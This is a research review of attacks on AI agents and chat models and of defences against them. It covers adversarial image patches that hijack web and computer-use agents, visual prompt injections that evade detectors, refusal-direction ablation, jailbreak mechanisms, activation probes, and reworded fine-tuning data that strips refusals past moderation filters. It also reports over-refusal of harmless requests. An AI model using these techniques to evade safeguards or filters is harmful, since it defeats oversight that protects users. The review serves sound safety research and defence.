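They also examined what happened after the VLM wrote its answer, whereas the Oxford researchers had only checked the text. They ran 600 cases in which working agents, built on five different VLMs, visited a page with a patch made for that VLM. The VLM wrote the target command in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised it as an action in 47.0%, and the change the attacker intended to make to the computer, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder, happened in 20.3%.

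The gap between writing the target text and causing harm differed greatly between agents. With the VLM Qwen3.5-4B, 55.8% of cases ended in real harm. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the target text every time but never caused the intended harm, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. Counting exact text matches can therefore greatly overstate the danger. The gap might have been smaller in the Oxford setup, where one answer contained the whole program, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents had to open a terminal and then type the command.

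The test favoured the attacker because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, and the patch could change pixel values by up to 32 levels. The user might not notice a successful attack, since some agents ran the malicious command and then continued the original task.

### Changing what an agent buys

An attacker who wants to sell something needs only a click from the VLM, not a complete program. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered one product or profile photo so that a shopping or booking agent would click on the attacker's listing. They ran the agents on 13 public websites and a simulated shop. On the public sites they swapped the image only in their own browser, so no customer saw it.

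The WebMirage attack addresses two problems that earlier attacks left open. An agent refers to each listing by a label such as "3" or "B", and the label changes when the page changes, so WebMirage rearranges the page during optimisation and updates the target label each time. It also analyses the agent's code to find which words of the VLM's answer determine the click, and optimises only those. This reduced the average target length from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the attack success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

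The 91.9% is for page layouts used in the optimisation. On other layouts, the ASR for one of the agents ranged from 61% to 95%, depending on the VLM and the kind of website. Chameleon, a rival attack that Han and colleagues adapted to the task, averaged 17.4% in the main test. Like Zhang, Li and colleagues, they tested a rival attack in the setting for which they had designed their own, so the low score doesn't mean that the agents are robust.

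Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, don't try to force any particular answer. When a VLM writes a word, its attention weights determine how much each part of the screenshot contributes. Their attack, PRAC, maximises the average of

$$\log \frac{\text{attention on the doctored image}}{\text{attention on the whole screenshot}}$$

over the relevant words and parts of the model. The competing products then have little influence on the choice. With a perturbation budget of 8, agents chose the doctored product out of five in 83.7% of tests, compared with 20.7% for the unaltered picture. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, the rate was 50.5%, compared with 11.2%.

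### How large is the risk?

Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents become as popular as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but it treats every user as a possible victim. An agent that runs a closed model may not be vulnerable, so the estimate should count only people whose agents are built on the attacked model or a closely related one. If there were a million such users, one in a thousand came across the image, and a fifth of those encounters ended in harm, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, the attack would compromise 200 computers.

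How closely related two models must be for an attack to transfer between them depends on the attack. Seip and Hein's images worked almost as well on three fine-tuned versions of the models they attacked, but much less well on a fourth. They had almost no effect on two small closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Han and colleagues measured attack success rates of 81% to 94% on close relatives and 4.5% to 24% on models from other families. The Oxford patch failed on other models in its own family, possibly because it had to make them output dozens of exact tokens instead of one click.

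Aichberger and colleagues also warn of a computer worm. In Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, Yarin Gal, one of the Oxford authors, described how it could spread. A doctored picture would make an agent repost it, and the agents of people who saw the post would do the same. The patches tested in the paper triggered only the memory overload and the website visit, so the worm remains a prediction. When the article appeared, no such image attacks were known outside experiments.

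### Hidden pixels or visible text?

Visible attacks are already in use. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, consists mainly of prompt injections found on pages that agents visited in real use. A prompt injection inserts an attacker's instructions into the material an agent reads while it works. *VPI-Bench* (2025) put visible instructions into 306 test cases on five platforms. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that work from screenshots and up to 100% of the time against agents that also use the page's code.

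Openly malicious instructions are fairly easy to filter out. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that several defences stopped nearly all of the pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*. They then wrote pop-ups that look harmless, such as a request to verify that the visitor is human, with a button that leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file. Without a defence, about 90% of these attacks succeeded. When an AI model rewrote each pop-up in up to ten rounds to get past a particular defence, the average success rate across all defences was about 92%. Against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, the success rate rose from 16% to 81% on agents that also use the page's code.

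None of this required access to model weights. The rewritten pop-ups also worked on agents using two other VLMs, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. Doctored images have transferred much less well between unrelated models.

Hidden pixels do help an attacker who has the weights. For comparison, Seip and Hein wrote "Choose this product" on the product's picture, and agents chose the product in only 35.5% of tests, less than half the rate for PRAC. Customers would also notice the words. Alasdair Paren, a co-author of the Oxford study, said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the group's transfer project that image attacks are far harder to detect and mitigate than prompt injection. The tests of defences partly support this, although the harmless-looking pop-ups were also hard to detect.

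### Can an agent defend itself?

Aichberger and colleagues propose a verifier that compares the agent's next action with the user's request and has no access to the screen, so a doctored image can't influence it. They also suggest blurring, cropping or recompressing screenshots, but warn that this may make the agent less accurate.

Han and colleagues tested several such measures against WebMirage. They used only tasks that the agents completed correctly without an attack, so accuracy with no defence is 100% by construction.

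| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Detector for malicious text on the page | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparison with separate image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Risk check on each action | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blurring | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Random noise of up to 8 levels | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise of up to 16 levels | 58.5% | 45.7% |

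Giving every listing a new random label at each step reduced the ASR from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy fell to 15.9% because the VLMs handled the unfamiliar labels badly. Han and colleagues suggest that training VLMs to use such labels might restore accuracy, but they don't know whether the protection would last.

Noise worked much better against Chameleon. With noise of up to 8 levels, its ASR on one website fell from 60.8% to 11.8% for LLaVA-1.5, but the pictures were visibly worse. One likely reason is that Chameleon has to produce an exact web address, which a single wrong token ruins, while WebMirage needs only a short command. Neither attack was optimised to withstand noise, so both tests may overstate how well noise protects. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression weakened PRAC considerably, but the attack recovered much of its strength once they included compression in the optimisation.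 Arnab and colleagues had defeated JPEG compression as a defence for image models in a similar way.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested a verifier of the kind the Oxford researchers propose. It lowered Chameleon's attack success rate from 43.8% to 36.4% for one agent on one website, but it also blocked some legitimate actions and slowed every step. Instructing the agent to ignore malicious content on the page made almost no difference.

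Bibi told Scientific American that developers could also retrain models on strong patches to make them resistant. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues similarly trained a pop-up detector on their attack pages. It stopped all the original pop-ups, but also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 77% for agents that also use the page's code.

The remaining approach is to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's permissions and requiring extra confirmation before it uses a terminal, copies files or changes system settings. Aichberger and colleagues advise users either to avoid such agents for now or to run them in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains no sensitive data. These measures don't depend on recognising a doctored image, so they could limit the damage from attacks that get past every detector.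 They offer less protection against WebMirage and PRAC, because the user asked the agent to choose a product. A verifier has the same difficulty, since the agent's action matches the request.

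## What does safety training change inside a language model?

Safety training seems to make small changes to a language model's weights that tend to make it refuse harmful requests and barely affect how it responds to others. Many jailbreaks succeed because they don't trigger these changes. Researchers disagree about how far the changes can be separated from the rest of what the model has learned.

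Jain and colleagues presented the Oxford group's main study of this question at NeurIPS in 2024. They examined activations, the vectors that a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has two weight matrices, processes each token's vector separately. The study focuses on the MLPs.

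### An artificial language of tasks and objects

Developers rarely release the version of a chat model that existed just before safety training, so outsiders can't tell which changes came from that stage. Jain and colleagues therefore trained their own small models, with about 3 million parameters and six blocks, on an artificial language in which every request combines tasks with an object. Whether a request is harmful depends on both the task and the object. "Design" is harmful with "bomb" but harmless with "cycle", and a request for the history of bombs is also harmless.

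In the artificial language, an object is a string of 15 to 25 tokens that follows grammar rules. A task is a token that stands for a fixed replacement of symbols. Each request names two tasks, and the correct answer is the string after both replacements. For example, suppose one task turns a into b, b into c and c into a, and another swaps a and c. Applied in that order, they turn "ab" into "bc" and then "ba". Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight are safe for one family of objects and two are safe for the other. A refusal is the "null" token repeated.

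The researchers compared three kinds of safety training. Let $\ell(y)$ be the model's error on an answer $y$, which is large when the model assigns that answer a low probability, and let $\ell_0(y)$ be the error before safety training. The preferred answer is $y^+$ and the unwanted one is $y^-$.

- Supervised safety fine-tuning minimises $\ell(y^+)$.
- Unlearning minimises $\ell(y^+) - \gamma\,\ell(y^-)$, so it also makes the unwanted answer less likely.
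- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises $\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta[\ell_0(y^+)-\ell(y^+)] - \gamma[\ell_0(y^-)-\ell(y^-)]\big)$, which rewards the model for favouring the preferred answer more than it did before.

The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part. All three methods worked on ordinary requests. The models produced the correct tokens for at least 98.6% of safe requests and the null token for at least 99.6% of unsafe ones.

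The attacks follow Alexander Wei and colleagues' division of jailbreaks into two types. In the first, a harmful instruction competes with a harmless one in the same prompt. In the second, the prompt takes a form that the model learned in pre-training but that safety training didn't cover, such as a less common language. The artificial equivalents mix safe and unsafe tasks, mix safe and unsafe objects, or use a task token that was missing from safety training. The table shows how accurately the models followed unsafe instructions after training at the higher of two learning rates.

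| Safety training | No attack | Mixed tasks | Mixed objects | Unfamiliar task token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The "no attack" column and the 99.6% refusal rate can't describe the same answers, because they add up to more than 100%. Both scores count correct tokens, and the researchers may have supplied the beginning of the expected answer for both. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

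### How the weights separate safe from unsafe requests

After safety training, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters of activations. Jain and colleagues measured this by comparing each request's activation $a(x)$ with the average for unsafe requests and the average for safe ones:

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x)-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\|_2 - \|a(x)-\mu_{\text{safe}}\|_2$$

An activation at a distance of 3 from the unsafe average and 1 from the safe average has $\tau = 3 - 1 = 2$. Safe requests should have positive values of $\tau$ and unsafe requests negative values. The gap between the two groups was widest in the deeper blocks, and wider for DPO and unlearning than for supervised training. The chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B showed the same clusters, but the pretrained Llama-2 did not.

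The measurement starts at the last token of the request, just before the model writes its answer, so the clusters may reflect the decision to refuse as much as any representation of harm.

To find the cause, the researchers subtracted the old weights $W$ of an MLP's first matrix from the new ones. A small example shows what they looked for in the difference, $\Delta W$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

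The old weights $W$ turn an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1, x_2, 0)$, so every output lies in the horizontal plane, which is the column space of $W$. The left null space of $W$ is the vertical direction, in which the old weights produce no output. $\Delta W$ turns the same input into $(0, 0, 2x_2)$, so its output is only in the vertical direction.

$\Delta W$ also responds only to $x_2$. A matrix's row space contains the input directions it responds to, and its null space contains the inputs it turns into zero. Suppose a safe request is represented as $(1, 0)$ and an unsafe one as $(0, 1)$. The new weights, $W + \Delta W$, turn the safe request into $(1, 0, 0)$, as before, and the unsafe one into $(0, 1, 2)$. Later layers can use the third number as a signal to refuse.

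Real matrices are more complicated than the example, so the researchers used singular value decomposition. It breaks a matrix into pairs of an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$, and each pair has a strength $\sigma_i$. The example has one pair, with $v = (0, 1)$, $u = (0, 0, 1)$ and $\sigma = 2$.

The output directions of the real $\Delta W$ were nearly at right angles to the column space of the old weights. This is partly expected, because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its column space spans at most a quarter of the 768 dimensions. On a scale where 1 means a right angle, even a random direction would score about $\sqrt{576/768}$, or 0.87. A comparison with a model that received further training in following instructions is more informative. That model's weight changes overlapped more with the old column space, so the output directions of safety training do seem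 unusual.

On the input side, Jain and colleagues computed $\sigma_i\, v_i^\top a$, the size of the response to an activation $a$ scaled to length 1. The response was close to zero for safe requests and much larger for unsafe ones, especially after DPO. They then varied the strength of the update with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe requests. This is better evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that the weight change affects behaviour.

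The checks on real models are less clean. Meta hasn't released an instruction-tuned Llama-2 without safety training, so the researchers subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat model's. The difference therefore includes everything the model learned about following instructions. Its outputs also lay mostly outside the column space of the pretrained weights, and activations changed more for unsafe requests than for safe ones. The test used 500 safe and 500 unsafe requests, all short and with the same task-and-object structure as the artificial language.

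### Sensitivity, a measure from image robustness

Jain and colleagues also measured how strongly a model reacts to small changes in its input, using the local Lipschitz constant, a standard tool in research on adversarial examples:

$$\operatorname{Lip}(x) = \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2$$

Here $f$ is the model's score for its most likely next token. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and its length is 5, so moving the input by 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.05.

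Safety training lowered this sensitivity for unsafe requests and raised it for safe ones, probably because refusals are nearly all alike, while useful answers depend on the details of the request. Jain and colleagues argue that lower sensitivity makes attacks harder to find, but their attack results only partly support this. DPO and unlearning resisted mixed tasks much better than supervised training did, but no method resisted mixed objects or unfamiliar task tokens, neither of which is a small change to a request.

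The image defences described earlier are another reason for caution, because several made gradients small or misleading without making the network robust. The local Lipschitz constant describes the slope at one point, so a small value doesn't rule out a steep change a short distance away.

The researchers also borrowed the white-box attack on continuous inputs. They added a few adjustable vectors to each request, limited the vectors' Euclidean norm to 1, and optimised them for ten gradient steps. This closely resembles an attack on an image.

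Successful attacks of every kind produced activations close to those of safe requests, and stronger attacks left a smaller gap between the clusters. The model's sensitivity also moved towards the level for safe requests, and $\Delta W$ hardly responded. On this account, a jailbreak works by failing to activate the safety mechanism rather than by overpowering it.

Part of this result follows from analysing only successful attacks, since a model that is about to answer will have activations typical of answering. The response of $\Delta W$ is more informative because it shows where the process failed.

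### Does safety have directions of its own?

Later training can weaken a language model's refusals. If safety training changed only a few directions that did nothing else, developers could protect those directions during later training. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers outside the Oxford group, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters.

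The researchers took the main output directions of the weight change from a pretrained model to its chat version. They then trained the chat model further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. This is called projection. For example, projecting $(3, 4)$ onto the first axis gives $(3, 0)$, which keeps 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length.

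Equal shares of the weight changes from harmful and useful training lay in these directions. But on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, keeping only the changes in the top quarter of the directions preserved 43% of the gain in maths accuracy and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with about 20% of each for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions matter for learning in general. When they trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers and removed the directions instead, usefulness and harmfulness fell together.

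The balance was less even on Llama-2 7B, where the top quarter of directions kept 40% of the gain in maths and 36% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions kept 30% and about 10%. This might mean the top directions are partly specific to safety, but the whole gain in maths was only ten percentage points, so rounding makes the comparison imprecise.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes from different kinds of training, using an overlap score that runs from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (the same space). Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles score 0.5. The largest overlap was between harmful and useful training. If safety had its own directions, the largest overlap should have been between chat training and harmful training, since one adds refusals and the other removes them.

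Because chat training teaches much more than safety, they repeated the tests after training pretrained models on safe answers alone. This had little effect, so the resulting models are poorly suited to finding a safety mechanism. On a scale from 1 to 5, the training reduced the harmfulness of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat version scored 1.74. The weight tests also gave similar results on a small Llama trained with DPO.

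The researchers compared activations from maths problems with activations from two sets of harmful text. The directions along which the sets spread overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful sets did not always overlap most with each other. But activations can spread along the same directions and still be separate. For example, one cloud of points around $(0, 5)$ and another around $(0, -5)$ can both spread along the same two axes, giving an overlap of 1, while a straight line still separates them. Even a simple classifier could presumably tell a competition maths problem from a harmful request, so a high overlap is weak evidence of whether a model treats them differently.

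The next table compares what the two studies measured.

| | Jain and colleagues | Ponkshe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change studied | Instruction-tuned to safety-trained; for Llama, pretrained to chat | Pretrained to chat; pretrained to safety-tuned |
| Compared with | The old weights, and the activations of safe and unsafe requests | Later changes from training on maths or harmful answers |
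| Side of the matrix | Outputs and inputs | Outputs |
| Requests | Safe and unsafe requests with the same structure | Maths problems and harmful text |
| Measure for activations | Distance from two averages | Overlap of main directions |

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Jain and colleagues' strongest evidence that the change is specific to safety is about which inputs trigger it, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested which directions it writes in. An update can react mainly to harmful requests and still write in directions that later training uses for maths. The clusters and the overlapping directions can also both be real.

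The studies lead to different expectations for real chat models. The results from the artificial language suggest that safety training makes a small, separate addition that someone could locate and protect. Ponkshe and colleagues found no such part in five real models. Their evidence should count for more on this point because they tested directly whether filtering out the directions removes harm without removing usefulness.

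### Refusal along a single direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) suggests an even simpler mechanism. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations over 128 harmless instructions from the average over 128 harmful ones. They did this at different layers and token positions, then chose the direction $\hat r$ that best controlled refusals.

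Erasing this direction replaces every activation $x$ with $x - \hat r\hat r^\top x$. For example, if $\hat r = (1, 0)$, then $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. Without the direction, the models answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests, and one replied that information on the benefits of yoga was potentially harmful.

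An equivalent change to the weights gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.2% on Qwen 7B. On Llama-2 7B, the ASR was 22.6% with the model's standard safety instructions in the prompt and 79.9% without them. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed for most models, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently.

This fits a finding from the artificial-language study: after DPO, 62% of the variation among unsafe requests lay along a single direction, compared with 12% among safe ones. Ponkshe and colleagues also consider their results compatible with a refusal direction. They think a direction that controls refusals in one finished model need not encode only safety or stay the same after further training.

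Later work has complicated the idea of a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime, tasks the model can't do and questions with missing information. Most pairs of directions were roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6). But adding any one direction had almost the same effect on how often the models refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

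*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two further challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, measured at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, measured just after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

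### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Arditi and colleagues tested one jailbreak string on a small Qwen model. The string lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. The attention of the heads that contributed most to refusal shifted from the request to the string. This supports Jain and colleagues' account, but only for one string and one model. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found a similar loss of the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B when an attack replaced the harmful object in a picture.

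Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) provide broader evidence for a shared mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and tested four chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed the average change in activations between a plain harmful request and its jailbroken version. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's activations while it processed other types of jailbreak. On prompts that had all succeeded before, the average attack success rate fell to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%.

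The vectors clearly have something in common, but it may be only their effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues showed that quite different directions can increase or decrease refusals in the same way. A vector from one jailbreak might therefore stop another by making the model refuse more, even if the two jailbreaks disabled refusal in different ways.

Consistent with this, Ball and colleagues also found that most of the effective jailbreaks reduced the model's internal harmfulness signal for the prompt, but the size of the reduction did not predict success. One role-play prompt had an attack success rate of 97% on Qwen 14B with only a small reduction in the signal.

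*HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately and found three patterns while the model was reading the prompt:

- DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact.
- PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but activated refusal.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both and produced activations close to those of harmless prompts.

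Only CodeAttack fully matches the description by Jain and colleagues. With DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, apparently too late to stop it.

An activation can also be closer to the safe average than to the unsafe one and still be unlike either. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured how far prompts lie from normal ones, allowing for how much normal prompts vary. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful requests, but 7.1 for jailbreaks made with GCG, the text optimiser. $\tau$ can't show this, because distances of 3 and 1 give the same result as distances of 103 and 101. So "similar to safe inputs" fairly describes how the model responds to many jailbreaks, but not everything in their activations.

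### Detecting harmful requests from activations

If a jailbreak stops a model from refusing but leaves traces in its activations, a separate detector may still find them. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built a detector in *Beyond Linear Probes* that uses more computation on difficult requests. James Oldfield led the work from Queen Mary University of London and Oxford, with Bibi as a co-author. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026.

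The usual detector is a linear probe. It averages the activations of all the prompt's tokens at one layer into a vector $z$, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Such a probe can't take account of combinations, such as two numbers that indicate harm only when both are large. Oldfield and colleagues add terms that can:

$$P(z) = w_0 + z^\top w_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,\big(z^\top u_{k,r}\big)^k$$

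The first two terms make up the linear probe. The term with $k = 2$ covers pairs of numbers, the term with $k = 3$ covers triples, and so on. Weighting every pair separately in a vector of 4,096 numbers would require almost 17 million weights, but 64 learned directions $u_{2,r}$ and their coefficients need only about 262,000.

The researchers train the terms one after another and freeze each before adding the next, so the detector works even if it stops early. It first uses the linear probe to estimate the probability that a request is harmful. With a threshold of 0.1, it stops if the estimate is 0.97 but computes the next term if the estimate is 0.6. Most requests are easy to classify, so on Gemma 3 this procedure often performed as well as the full detector while using only slightly more parameters per request than a linear probe.

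They trained the detectors on WildGuardMix, about 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many written as attacks, and tested them on 1,700 others. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. If those shares are 90% and 86%, F1 is about 88.

| Model monitored | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial |
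|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B (base) | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (base) | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial had the highest score in each row, but it beat the linear probe by at most 1.35 points. The paper also reports accuracy gains of up to 10% on particular categories of harmful prompt. A simpler probe that uses only pairs did slightly better on Llama, at 84.78. All these differences are small compared with the drop in score between the validation prompts, which came from the same collection as the training data, and the less familiar test prompts. For Gemma, the polynomial's score fell from 98.34 to 88.86.

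Plain linear probes score well, which also limits what the overlap results of Ponkshe and colleagues can mean. A linear rule can largely separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if their activations share the same main directions. Two of the four models were base models without chat training, so much of the information needed to detect harm is present before safety training begins. Safety training may mainly connect that information to a refusal.

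The polynomial can also show how much each pair of numbers contributed to a decision, but so far this explains little. For a request about building a nuclear bomb, the total score was 18.11, and the most influential pairs added about 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues concentrated on harmful prompts and left harmful answers to future work. The test prompts were written without knowledge of these detectors, so the test results don't show how well the detectors would withstand an adaptive attack.

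## Must fine-tuning weaken a model's safety training?

Downstream fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a user's own data, can weaken the model's refusals even if the data are harmless, but it doesn't have to. The result depends on the data, how they are written, the model, and how much training changes its weights. Two papers with Oxford co-authors propose ways to avoid the damage. Proofs and experiments by researchers elsewhere don't establish their claim that some loss of safety is unavoidable, though they support a weaker one.

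The concern dates from 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, two harmless collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. According to results cited by Eiras and colleagues, after one pass through the data the models complied with 16.1% of harmful requests when trained on Alpaca and 12.1% when trained on Dolly. The usual explanation is that training on such data rewards a model for doing whatever the user asks, so it forgets some of what it learned about when to refuse.

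Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online interface. These companies can screen the data for harmful content, but screening can't catch harmless data that weakens a model's safety training.

### Ordinary and altered task data

In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras and colleagues asked whether the same happens with task data, in which every question has a correct answer that a program can check. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for one pass on seven standard datasets, each with about 5,000 to 100,000 training examples, then gave it harmful requests from two test sets.

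They also acted as a malicious customer trying to remove the refusals without alerting a filter. They kept the questions and answers but changed how the examples were written. One version added a framing that stresses obedience. Another used a language model to turn each question and answer into an instruction and a full response, and a third combined the two. The table gives the ASR after training on the ordinary version and on whichever altered version raised it most.

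| Training data | Harmful Instructions: ordinary / altered | Harmful Questions: ordinary / altered |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0% / 23% | 17% / 56% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% / 45% | 17% / 59% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0% / 84% | 18% / 81% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 0% / 52% | 16% / 63% |
| OpenBookQA (sentence completion) | 0% / 34% | 15% / 54% |
| PIQA (sentence completion) | 0% / 80% | 14% / 79% |
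| WinoGrande (sentence completion) | 0% / 63% | 15% / 74% |

The original model scored 0% and 19%, so ordinary task data did no measurable harm, while the altered data did a great deal. Eiras and colleagues' figures also show large increases in harm on BoolQ, although they describe it as an exception on which no version markedly increased harm. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any version, compared with 70% of the openly harmful examples in an earlier attack by Qi's team.

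No single alteration worked on every dataset. On GSM8K, the obedience framing led to an attack success rate of 45%, while the rewritten instructions led to only 2%. On HellaSwag, each had little effect alone (0.6% and 5%), but combining them raised the rate to 84%. The attacker also can't choose which harmful requests the model will start to answer.

The versions differed in the amount of training data as well as in wording. The researchers trained on the full datasets in the ordinary and obedience versions, but on only 1% of the examples in the two rewritten versions. On PIQA, more passes through the rewritten data lowered both the ASR and the accuracy, so some of the damage may come from stopping early. Wording clearly matters too, because the obedience version had as many examples as the ordinary one and still raised the ASR to between 34% and 45% on three datasets.

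Tests on two other models, using only PIQA, gave similar results. The ordinary data left Llama-3 8B at 0% and raised GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, to 0.2%. The altered versions raised GPT-3.5 to between 28% and 56%.

### Safety examples in the user's format

A provider can mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's data. Earlier studies had found that this preserves refusals when a model learns from everyday instructions, but it often failed with the altered task data. Eiras and colleagues think it failed because the safety examples look different from the customer's. The model can then learn to refuse only requests that look like the safety examples, and an attacker can write harmful requests in the style of the customer's data instead.

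Their remedy, Paraphrase, removes this difference. Before training, another language model rewrites each safety example in the style of four of the customer's examples, keeping the refusal as the answer. For instance, if the customer's data consist of sentences to complete, a harmful request becomes a sentence whose correct completion is a refusal. The provider doesn't need to know how the customer produced the data.

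The next table gives the ASR on Harmful Instructions for Llama-2 7B after training on the version with both alterations. The researchers set the proportion of safety examples at 50%.

| Training data | No safety examples | Plain safety examples | 100 longest safety examples | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 51.9% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| PIQA | 79.8% | 77.1% | 72.9% | 0.2% |

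The paper summarises its results as below 1% for Paraphrase and 5% to 84% for the baselines. The 84% comes from training with no safety examples. With plain or long safety examples, the highest figure for this model was 77%.

On PIQA, a 1% proportion of rewritten data brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% in most cases. The other two methods never got it below 40% against the combined version, even at a proportion of 50%. On GPT-3.5, a 10% proportion of rewritten data reduced the ASR to zero for every version of the data, while plain safety examples left it as high as 24%.

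Honest customers lose little accuracy with Paraphrase. It lowered accuracy after training on the ordinary data from 81.2% to 80.6% on PIQA and from 93.6% to 91.9% on HellaSwag. The model also tended to refuse more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo, than with the other methods, but still fewer than the original Llama-2, which refused 78% of them.

Adding safety examples in the wrong format can make a model less safe. When Eiras and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on ordinary PIQA data, mixing in the 100 longest safety examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 39%. Paraphrase avoided this, but the provider may have to rewrite its whole safety dataset for every customer. The researchers also suggest, without testing it, that a customer could write examples designed to mislead the rewriting model.

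### Are the training settings to blame?

Kim and colleagues returned to fine-tuning on everyday instructions and argued that poor training settings cause most of the damage to safety. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Dolly using Qi's settings. The resulting model complied with 83 of 520 harmful requests (16.0%), which broadly reproduces the original finding.

They then varied the learning rate (which scales each update to the weights), the batch size (the number of examples used to compute each gradient), the number of gradients combined in each update, and the number of passes through the data. The best combination reduced harmful answers to 24 of 520, or 4.6%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so the model was not safer simply because it had learned less.

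Kim and colleagues base their explanation on the "safety basin", an idea ShengYun Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. The idea is that a model keeps refusing harmful requests while its weights stay within a region around their original values, but large or erratic updates can move them out of it. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights. The refusals disappeared at a certain noise level, while usefulness declined only slowly. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to comply with harmful requests more often.

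The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. The ASR was 0.0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a third instruction dataset, and 0.2% after training on 50,000. These models scored higher on MT-Bench than the one trained on Dolly. ORCA resembles safety data slightly more than Dolly and Alpaca do, but the researchers think the resemblance is too weak to explain the result.

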